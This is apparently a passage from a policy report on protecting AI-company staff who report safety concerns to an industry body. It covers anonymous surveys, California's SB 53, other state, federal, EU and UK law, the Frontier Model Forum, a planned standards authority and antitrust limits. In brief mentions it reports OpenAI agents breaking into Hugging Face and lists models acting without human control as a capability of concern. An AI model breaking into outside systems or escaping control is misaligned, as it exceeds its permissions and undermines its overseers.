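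Chassang tested the method with Laura Boudreau, Ada González-Torres and Rachel Heath at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed workers by phone about harassment by their managers, using garbling for some workers and direct questions for others. When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. After correcting for the answers the computer had changed, garbling raised these rates by 290%, 271% and 45%, which implies rates of about 6%, 7% and 14%.

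The researchers also tried having interviewers build rapport with the workers, and not asking which team they belonged to, but neither significantly increased reporting. This suggests that the workers cared most about being able to deny what they had said, though the result comes from one manufacturer in an industry very unlike AI. Garment workers may also have more reason to fear a direct question than highly paid engineers do. The increase might be larger or smaller at AI companies, but the experiment is a reason to distrust a low number of complaints when people have no safe way to make them.

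A garbled survey can't prove any single case, because nobody can tell which "yes" answers are real. It also needs many respondents. With 400, the estimate of 12.5% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With only the 12 people who knew about Heron, the margin would be over 30 points, making the result useless.

An AI body could survey staff at every developer twice a year, asking the same question each time. If 12% of staff at one company and 2% at another said their teams had skipped required tests, the body would have grounds to ask the first company for its records, and the company would have no individual reporter to look for. The body would need a way to reach staff without letting their employers choose who took part. Ana could answer truthfully with little risk, but the survey would not affect her launch unless the body asked for the records in time.

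## Whether the law protects a report made to an industry body

De-identification and garbled surveys make a report harder to trace, but a company may still work out who sent it. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. If Ana's company learned that she had told an industry body about the skipped test, she would be protected only if a law covered both her concern and reports made to that kind of body.

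A report is harder to protect when an employee can't say that anyone broke the law, but who receives it is usually the bigger problem. Most American whistleblower laws list who may receive a report, and an industry body is almost never on the list. In Britain and the European Union, protection depends mainly on whether her employer has authorised the body to receive reports.

### California's SB 53

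SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and added section 1107.1, on whistleblowers, to California's Labor Code. According to the text on FindLaw, the section protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's own safety rules. The law therefore covers some dangers that involve no violation.

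Section 1107.1 protects an employee only if she reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. An industry body is not on this list, so if Ana wrote only to one, the section would not stop her company from dismissing her. Nor would it free her from a confidentiality agreement, because its ban on gagging clauses covers only reports to the same recipients. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been talking to outside safety organisations, which aren't on the list either.

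California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5, protects employees in every job, but only if they report a suspected violation of law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it covers reports to a government agency, a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry. California courts also allow lawsuits over dismissals that violate public policy, but the policy has to come from a constitution, statute or regulation, so a company's checklist doesn't qualify.

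Ana may do better to argue that her company broke the law than that it created a danger. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company promised in its framework to test the final version of each model, skipping the test broke the law, and any employee could report it to the Attorney General. If the promise appeared only in an internal checklist, she would have to show a catastrophic risk. She should therefore read the published framework before she writes to anyone.

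### What critics say about SB 53

Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. Ana probably counts if she helps to run the biological tests, but an engineer who only noticed a blank row in the test results might not.

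Contractors aren't covered, although developers often hire them to test models. Amendments to the bill removed them and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible for protection.

The threshold for danger is high. *Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. LawAI objects that nobody can calculate such a risk for a new technology, and that a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. The risk of people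 using a model for a huge cyberattack would not qualify either if a human directed the attack.

Many disputes fall well below this threshold. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Risks like the ones she raised would probably not count as catastrophic.

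An employee who does qualify has to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge must consider the effect of her dismissal on colleagues who might speak up, and can order the company to keep her on while the case continues and to pay her lawyer.

Fines deter retaliation much less than the threat of a lawsuit by the employee. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large".

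### Could an industry body run the internal process?

SB 53 requires large developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. The developer must update the reporter monthly and share reports and responses with its officers and directors quarterly, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

LawAI points out that the law doesn't define "reasonable", so the company's own lawyers might run the process. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the reporter. An employee may use the process if she believes her report in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

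The text doesn't seem to prevent a developer from hiring an outside body to run this process, and several developers could hire the same one. But the report has to go "to the large frontier developer", and the body's staff are neither Ana's managers nor covered employees. If the company dismissed her, she would have to argue that she had reported to a colleague with authority to investigate and that the body had only passed the report on.

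The argument would be stronger if the developer had appointed the body in writing and the body had promptly passed on her report. It would be weak if the body had kept the report while it looked for a pattern across companies. No court appears to have ruled on this.

### Connecticut, New York and Illinois

Connecticut's governor signed a law covering frontier developers on 27 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). The whistleblower section took effect on 1 October. It uses the same thresholds as California's law, 50 people and $1 billion, but leaves out a model evading its developer's control, which California includes as one way a catastrophe could happen.

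The provision on reporting catastrophic risks in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) doesn't list who may receive a report. Ana could argue that she may therefore report to anyone. But the only people the provision mentions are managers and covered colleagues with authority to investigate, so a court would more likely conclude that it concerns reports inside the company.

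The section is also weakly drafted, because it forbids a developer to have a rule, policy or contract that permits retaliation but doesn't clearly forbid the retaliation itself. Few companies would have a written policy of dismissing people who warn of a catastrophe. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1,000 per violation. The section also refers to the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations to a public body.

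From 1 January 2027, large developers in Connecticut must run an anonymous internal reporting process much like California's, but with "reasonable updates" instead of monthly ones. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says the law is narrower than those in California and New York because it focuses on internal reporting and whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day but has no comparable whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes. Staff in New York rely on a general statute, Labor Law section 740. It would suit Ana's concern better than SB 53 does, because it protects contractors as well as employees and applies to any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths.

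But section 740 protects reports only to a supervisor or a public body, and an employee must usually try to tell her employer before going to a public body. Ana could tell her manager about the test and then use the Attorney General's portal. If she wrote to a trade association instead, the statute would not protect her.

Illinois law may come closest to protecting a report made to an industry body. Since January 2025, the state's Whistleblower Act appears to cover reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if the supervisor tells the employer about the report. An industry body that has a contract with each developer might qualify. For the protection to apply, it would have to tell the company about every report, which it would normally do anyway when asking for a response.

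### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

The bill would protect people who report dangers even if no law has been broken. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, though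 only for government employees, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it.

Legisletter's *S. 1792* summarises the bill as protecting reports to Congress, the Justice Department or the worker's own boss, so an employee who told only an industry body would not be protected. One who told a listed recipient and won her case could get her job back with double the pay she had lost.

Advocates for AI whistleblowers have not asked for more protection for reports to an industry body. National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) listed seven things such a law should contain. It proposed protecting reports made inside companies and to Congress, regulators and law enforcement, but did not mention an industry body.

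In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent but failed. Any single senator can block this shortcut, as CBS News explains in a report on another bill, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The Legal 500 described Grassley's bill as still pending on 5 November.

The protections could also become law through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical version as an amendment to that bill. Negotiators had not settled the bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, and there is no evidence that the final text will include the amendment.

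If neither route works before this Congress ends in early January, senators will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control the Senate, as Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point out in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Several of the bill's sponsors are Democrats, so the change may not hurt its chances.

### Dodd-Frank after *Digital Realty*

Under a Supreme Court ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect people who report only to FINRA, which shows how strictly American courts can read a law's list of who can receive a report. The case began when Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about what he believed were violations of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC, and he sued under the Act.

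In February 2018, the court ruled unanimously against Somers. The act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the commission, and he had not done so. He had gone to people who could have fixed the problem, but the judges would not extend the definition to cover him.

An engineer who told an industry body that her company had misled investors about its tests would lose for the same reason. The SEC's 120-day rule would not help her, because it concerns the timing of awards. If her concern had nothing to do with investors, Dodd-Frank would not apply.

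### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive is more flexible about who can receive a report. Article 8 requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, but allows them to have it run by a third party, which must protect the reporter's identity. If a developer appointed an industry body to run its channel, a report to that body would count as an internal report, with full protection from retaliation.

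Companies with 50 to 249 workers may also share resources for receiving and investigating reports. Larger companies can't, so frontier developers would each need their own channel. They could still appoint the same body to run their channels, as ten British banks could hire the same contractor, but it would have to keep each company's reports separate. It could probably tell all the companies about a common problem if it left out every name.

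Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive to breaches of the act. A breach can include conduct that is technically lawful but would "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules.

Ana may not need that phrase, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. Skipping a biological test after further training could break that duty, and so be unlawful in Europe, even if no American law required the test.

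The body would have seven days to acknowledge her report and up to three months from that acknowledgment to give her feedback. It could therefore obey the directive without answering her before the launch.

The directive would not protect an engineer who reported to an industry body that the developer had not appointed. It covers internal reports, reports to public authorities and, in some circumstances, disclosures to the public, and a confidential letter to a trade association is none of these. National laws can give more protection than the directive. An engineer employed in California by an American company would also have to show that a European law applied to her.

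### Britain

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. The worker doesn't have to identify a violation. Most of the rules are now in the Employment Rights Act 1996.

Of these laws, section 43C of that act contains the clearest answer to Ana's question. If a worker reports to someone outside the company under a procedure "whose use by him is authorised by his employer", the law treats the report as made to the employer. A British developer could therefore protect reports to an industry body by adding a sentence to its whistleblowing policy.

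A worker may have protection even without authorisation, but section 43G sets stricter conditions. She must reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true, and she must not act for personal gain. She also needs a reason for reporting outside her employer, such as a reasonable fear of retaliation or an earlier report to her employer. A tribunal must also find her decision to report reasonable, taking into account who received the report, how serious the danger was, and whether she broke a duty of confidentiality to a customer or other third party.

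Suppose Ana worked in London and her manager had ignored her when she told him about the test. If she then reported it to a respected safety body that kept the report confidential, she would have a fair chance of protection under section 43G. She might not if she reported it to a trade association whose committee included her employer's rivals, because the tribunal could ask why she had given them its secrets.

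If her report qualified, any confidentiality clause that forbade it would be void, and a tribunal could award unlimited compensation for unfair dismissal. But her protection would depend on a judgement made long after she sent the report, so a cautious engineer might reasonably decide not to report.

### What the company could sue over

A company could also sue an employee, most simply for breaking her confidentiality agreement, whether or not it dismissed her. Whistleblowers told the SEC in 2024 that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities, according to the National Law Review. OpenAI says it has fixed its agreements. California now bans such clauses for reports about the dangers and violations that SB 53 covers, but a clause that forbids reports to a trade association could still be valid.

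Trade-secret law is more dangerous because damages can be large. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Ana's letter doesn't qualify because she sent it to an industry body. Even if she takes her concern to a lawyer, she may not have immunity, because the concern may not be about a violation of law.

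The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In 2016, a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the insurer Unum's case against an employee who gave company documents to his lawyer. The judge could not yet tell whether the employee had used them only to report a violation.

Ana can reduce this risk by leaving out anything the body doesn't need. Saying that the team did not repeat the biological test after further training probably reveals much less of value than the test questions, scores or training method would. The body could check the rest with the company.

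Defamation is a smaller worry, though even a weak claim can cost a lot to defend. If she wrote that a named manager had falsified a result, he could sue, but truth is a defence. California also protects statements made without malice between people who share an interest in the subject. In England, a company must show that a statement caused or was likely to cause it serious financial loss, which a confidential letter to one intake officer rarely would.

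Under the EU directive, a person who reports through a route it covers isn't liable for defamation or for revealing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. She has the same protection if an industry body runs the employer's channel.

### The body's own files

European data protection law lets a manager accused in a report ask the industry body for a copy of the information it holds about him, including any available information about its source. The law also protects the reporter's rights, and governments can limit access to whistleblowing files, so the body can usually withhold her name. It would still have to remove details that identified her before sending him anything. California's privacy law mainly applies to for-profit businesses, so a non-profit association there would receive fewer such requests.

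Courts are a greater threat. In the United States, a developer that suspects a leak but doesn't know who is responsible could sue an unnamed defendant and then demand the industry body's records. The body's promise of confidentiality would not by itself defeat that demand. A judge might restrict who could see the files, or require the developer to show first that it had a real case. A California appeals court set such a requirement in 2008 in *Krinsky v. Doe 6*, a case about an anonymous poster on a financial message board.

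English courts can also order an outsider to name a wrongdoer. In 1980, the House of Lords required Granada Television to reveal who had given it confidential documents from British Steel. Parliament then passed a law to protect journalists' sources, but an industry body that didn't publish anything would struggle to use it.

Reporters are safest when the body doesn't hold their names, as is the case with NASA once it has returned a pilot's identification strip. An AI body would have to delete names on a regular schedule, because a court could punish it for destroying evidence if it started deleting after it learned of a possible lawsuit.

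### Ways to close the gap

Lawmakers could add the industry body to the list of recipients. Britain's official list of outsiders to whom workers may report already includes a charity, the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children. A minister can add a body to that list without a new act of Parliament. California could similarly protect reports to any body its Attorney General approved, and withdraw approval from one that leaked names or suppressed complaints.

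Changing the law to cover reports made to an industry body would give staff the clearest protection, but it would be slow. The federal bill had been pending for almost 18 months by November 2026, even though the recipients it covers are much less controversial than a trade association. Each state would also have to change its own law. Legislators would have good reason to refuse if the companies on the body's board could read the reports.

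A contract could protect people who report faster. Each developer could agree not to dismiss, sue or try to identify anyone who reported to the body in good faith, much as the Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for some pilots who report to NASA. The developer could also name the body as an authorised recipient in its whistleblowing policy and employment contracts, which would bring in the British and European protections. Staff should have the right to enforce the promise themselves, because a body that depended on the developer's fees might not want to.

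Developers would want to limit their promise, probably by excluding model weights and source code, which a safety report hardly ever needs. They could not waive the claims of a customer or chip supplier whose secrets appeared in a report. A company could also leave the scheme, so its promise would have to continue to cover every report made before it left. A contract would also not give an employee all the protections of a statute. Unless the contract provided otherwise, she would have to prove why the company had dismissed her.

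Reporters could go through a lawyer instead, as they do at Psst. Their conversations with the lawyer would normally be privileged, and the lawyer could tell the industry body about the problem without naming them. The lawyer could also send the report at the same time to California's Attorney General, or to another recipient where the law protects people who report.

But lawyers are expensive unless a charity pays, and finding one takes time. The trade-secret immunity does not clearly cover what a lawyer then tells a trade association, and American courts don't always treat a client's name as privileged. The lawyer also has to represent the reporter, because if she worked for the industry body, the privilege would belong to the body, which could waive it.

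The most ambitious remedy would be a law modelled on the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals send reports of errors to patient safety organisations. These organisations may be private but must meet federal conditions. The reports and the analysis of them are privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain them or use them in court. The lawyer can still get the patient's medical records, because a hospital can't make an ordinary record secret by sending a copy to the organisation.

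The same act bars hospitals and other providers from punishing someone for reporting in good faith directly to a patient safety organisation. A nurse fired for such a report can sue for reinstatement and back pay. Congress has already protected reports to private bodies outside the employer, which weakens any claim that such protection would be unworkable for AI.

Because of the privilege, an injured patient's family may never see the hospital's most honest account of what went wrong. Courts have also disagreed with hospitals about its limits. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover incident records that state law required hospitals to keep.

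In AI, a broad privilege could let a developer send embarrassing material to the industry body and then refuse to show it to anyone harmed by a model. It would also be hard to combine with published rulings like the PMCPA's. A narrower privilege could cover the reporter's identity and her words but leave the company's test records open to courts and regulators. Ana would have the protection she needs, and courts and regulators could still find out whether anyone had run the test.

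### Who may receive a report under each law

The answers in the last column assume that the reporter tells only the industry body.

| Law | Covers a lawful danger? | Protected recipients | Covers an industry body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if catastrophic and the employee is "covered" | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, covered colleague who can investigate | No; arguable if it runs the employer's internal process |
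| California, Labor Code 1102.5 | No | Government agency, manager, colleague who can investigate, public inquiry | No |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Yes, if catastrophic and the employee is "covered" | None listed; the wording suggests managers and colleagues | Probably not |
| New York, Labor Law 740 (RAISE adds nothing) | Yes | Supervisor, public body | No |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Yes | Includes government agencies and supervisors | Possibly, if it has a contract with the employer |
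| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes | Congress, Justice Department, the worker's boss | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act | No | SEC | No |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | Employer's channel, public authorities, the public in some cases | Yes, if the employer appoints it |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes | Employer, authorised outsider, lawyer, listed bodies, others if reasonable | Yes, if the employer authorises it; sometimes if not |
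| US Patient Safety Act (health care only) | Yes | Patient safety organisation, or the employer for forwarding to one | Yes, if it meets the federal conditions |

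## The AI industry's own bodies and the limits set by competition law

Developers could promise by contract not to punish staff who report to an outside body. The obvious candidates to run that body are the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's trade association, and a standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up. Neither is known to have offered staff a reporting channel. If either did, the channel would rest on an agreement among competitors, so competition law would limit what the organization could tell its members and how it could punish them.

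### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, the Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps companies and governments share information. It concentrates on large dangers to the public, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

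The board has six members, one from each company, and most of them work on policy or public affairs. If Ana's employer belonged to the Forum, it would hold one of the six seats on the board that would oversee whoever read her report. The Forum doesn't appear to have anything like the PMCPA's Appeal Board, which has an independent majority.

The Forum doesn't have much money either. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, less than the PMCPA's income of £3.06 million. Hiring six specialists to run a channel, at $300,000 each, would cost $1.8 million, or 60% of its 2025 revenue. Its members could easily pay more, though. The four founders and several philanthropic donors have already supported a $12 million research fund, which the Forum now manages.

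The Forum would do better on competence. It holds regular meetings of biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies, and in May 2025 it published a paper on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Someone there would probably understand at once why Ana worries about an old test result.

### What the companies tell each other

In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers:

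- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as a group that is trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control

Sharing is voluntary. The companies' own experts and lawyers helped define its scope, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The system was in place by February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, described it in testimony that June as a private channel. Outsiders know little about how much the companies use it, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details unclear.

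This channel carries information from one company to another. An employee may be the person who discovers a jailbreak, but her company decides whether to tell the others. Ana's concern also doesn't fit the agreement's list, which has no category for a test that nobody ran. If her company had repeated the test and found that the model could help someone make a weapon, it could have warned its rivals about a capability of concern.

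The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued in May that people confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response, and may therefore build systems that do none of them well. Its slides for a workshop that month describe incident reports as going one way, typically from a company to an authority, within a set time after the event. Incident response involves a company's internal teams and the people affected. These distinctions are sensible, but an employee's report about her own company is a fourth kind of exchange. If the Forum added such reports to its existing channel without keeping them separate, her report could reach her employer's competitors.

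### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wanted the government to back it, and suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. He thought the industry would have to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need talented staff and a lot of computing power (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

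OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

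Under the plan, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also set benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The companies were still considering whether the authority should test models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, and had contacted Arati Prabhakar, a former head of the White House science office.

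None of these accounts mentions reports from staff. No later news of the plan seems to have appeared by early December, so it isn't known whether the launch is on schedule or what the authority could do to a company that broke its standards.

The plan leaves out two of FINRA's most important features, compulsory membership and supervision by the SEC. Presumably, membership of the AI authority would be voluntary, so a developer could leave if it disliked a question about a skipped test, and no agency would review the authority's decisions.

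Some developers may never join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards because he thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use, calls safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel". Bill Gates complains instead that self-regulation isn't enough.

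Zuckerberg's position has some merit, because a company that can't blame a shared standard may take more care, and a shared standard can be a bad one. But his position would leave the authority unable to make Meta respond to concerns from its staff. The authority could still accept a report from a Meta engineer, pass it to a regulator with the engineer's consent, or use it to warn other companies.

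### The White House accord

Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement that the White House brokered on 29 September. It calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough authority, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump described the agreement as "morally binding", but it included no means of enforcement.

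CNA reported that the White House met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and announced a timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

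The published milestones don't mention staff reports either. A company could easily add them, for example by giving every employee the right to speak to the auditor in private and sending the board committee a summary of what the auditor heard. But if Ana's nine days began on 4 December, her company could release the model before it had to hire an auditor.

A recent news story supports giving staff such a right. On the day the companies signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball writes that, according to company emails the newspaper saw, executives had pushed for faster testing.

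### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law from 1890, forbids businesses to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, regardless of their effect. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. A business that wins a lawsuit over an illegal agreement can collect three times its losses.

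The contract that sets up the channel is an agreement among competitors, and so is any promise the members make to each other to act on what they learn from it, but Ana's report is not.

A good cause doesn't excuse an agreement that harms competition. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead engineers to do unsafe work. The court held that Congress had chosen competition, and that the society could not defend its ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

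Companies used to have more official guidance on these limits. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce competition law, published guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the objection of Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, and do not seem to have replaced them. The withdrawal matters less for AI than it might have, because the guidelines' safe harbour generally covered only groups with no more than 20% of a market, and frontier developers together would surely have exceeded that.

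In 2023 the two agencies also withdrew guidance on health care that many other industries had relied on. It had allowed competitors to exchange certain statistics if a third party collected them, the data were at least three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five companies, none of which contributed more than 25% of the total.

An AI body could still use those conditions as a rule of thumb, though they no longer give it legal protection. Suppose staff at six developers sent it nine reports of skipped tests, and four of them, or 44%, were about one company. If the body published the total, a rival that knew its own number might work out too much about the others. The body should wait for more reports or describe the problem without a number.

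A 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which appears to remain in force, says that companies are unlikely to break competition law by sharing technical information about attacks, such as the signature of a piece of malware. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls the statement a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and threats, as the Forum's members do. Discussing a model's capabilities, its release date, or the pace of development carries more legal risk, because companies compete on all of these.

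### Reports that carry rivals' secrets

An employee who reports a skipped test will often mention the launch date, since the date makes the report urgent. If the channel passed the date on, rivals would learn about the company's plans. American courts examine such an exchange more closely if the market has few competitors and the information is recent, concerns the future and identifies a company, and all four conditions would hold here.

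European law is stricter. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat information shared through a trade association much like information companies share directly. If a company receives a rival's plans even once and stays in the market, the authorities can presume that it used them, unless it publicly objected or reported the matter.

This danger depends mostly on who reads the reports. A channel staffed by people on loan from member companies would create it from the start, while permanent staff who never discuss individual reports with the board would largely avoid it. The guidelines suggest giving sensitive information to a separate "clean team" or an independent trustee. The PMCPA's rule keeping its staff off cases about a recent employer would also be worth copying.

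### A launch in March

Suppose an engineer at company A writes to a shared channel in February 2027 to report that A will launch a model on 16 March without repeating its biological-weapons test. She adds other details she thinks might help, including the model's score on a coding test, a discount A has offered a large customer, and a rumour that company B will launch in April.

| Part of the report | Member firms | Channel's staff | Regulator |
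|---|---|---|---|
| Further training can make an old test result worthless | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A won't repeat the test | Only A | Yes | Yes, if the law may require the test or the danger is serious |
| A will launch on 16 March | Only A | Yes | Yes, if it needs to act before then |
| The coding score | No | Delete | No |
| The discount | No | Delete | No |
| The rumour about B | No, not even A | Delete | No |
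| The engineer's name | No | One intake officer | Only if she agrees or a court orders it |

The members need only the first row. They can check their own models without knowing who made the mistake. If B knew about A's launch, it might rush to release its own model first, or drop its own test because A had dropped one. B might also relax and charge its customers more until March, which is the kind of harm competition authorities usually worry about.

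A rival could still identify A even if the channel removed its name from the warning. If everyone in the industry knew that only two companies had a model nearly ready, the rival would have an even chance of guessing which one had skipped the test. The channel could instead put the warning in a monthly bulletin that goes out whether or not anyone has reported anything.

The channel also has to be careful when it asks A about the test. If it mentions B's plans, it will have passed a secret from one competitor to another. The safest course is to ask reporters, before they write, to leave out prices, customers and anything they have heard about other companies.

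Whether to tell a regulator depends on what A has promised. If A's published safety framework requires the test, skipping it would break SB 53, and the channel could alert California's Attorney General. If only an internal checklist requires it, the channel might wait until A had refused to answer before going to a regulator, or go at once if the engineer had evidence that the model could really help someone make a weapon. Competition law rarely prevents this, because telling an authority about a danger doesn't tell a rival anything.

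In March 2025 the Forum proposed a similar sorting of results from biological safety tests into three tiers: some for the public, some for trusted experts, and some that companies should keep private. The tiers reflect the danger that a result could help an attacker. Whoever runs a reporting channel would need to assess separately whether a result could help a competitor.

### Punishing a member together

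Suppose A launches without the test, and the other members want to punish it. *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, a 1963 Supreme Court case, shows how this can go wrong. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, didn't belong to the exchange but had private telephone lines to several firms that did. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to cut the lines. It refused to tell Silver why, and his business suffered.

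The court held that the members would normally have broken the Sherman Act by cutting Silver off together. The exchange's duty under securities law to police its members might have justified the order, but the exchange could not rely on that duty because it had given Silver no notice, explanation or hearing.

The court softened this in 1985, in a case about an office-supplies cooperative that had expelled a shop without a hearing. It held that courts should not automatically condemn an expulsion for lack of a fair procedure unless the group has market power or controls something a business needs in order to compete. Losing a seat at the Forum probably wouldn't ruin a developer, but losing access to computing power might. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computers to other AI companies, and if they jointly refused to serve A, they would be in much greater legal danger than if the channel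 published a critical ruling.

A cautious body would therefore tell A what the complaint is, let it reply, have people from outside the industry decide, and allow an appeal. It would limit penalties to publication, an audit, or suspension from membership. The British drug industry did roughly this with Novo Nordisk.

Government supervision would help protect an industry body from antitrust liability. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the stock exchange to fix its members' commissions because the SEC had the power to review the rates and was actively using it. FINRA can rely on the same principle. The AI authority lost most of its chance to do so when the companies decided, partly out of necessity, to proceed without federal oversight.

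Section 1 could also protect staff. If developers agreed not to hire anyone who had used the channel, they would be limiting competition for workers, and a researcher refused a job under the agreement might be able to sue. But she would need evidence of the agreement, and the firms that paid for the construction blacklist kept their agreement hidden for years.

### Rules that are too strict, or too lax

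A complaints body needs rules to judge complaints against, and the companies that write those rules may be tempted to use them to exclude a competitor. This happened in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. An American fire-safety association publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt as law. The code allowed steel tubing for electrical wires, and Indian Head wanted the association to approve its cheaper plastic tubing as well.

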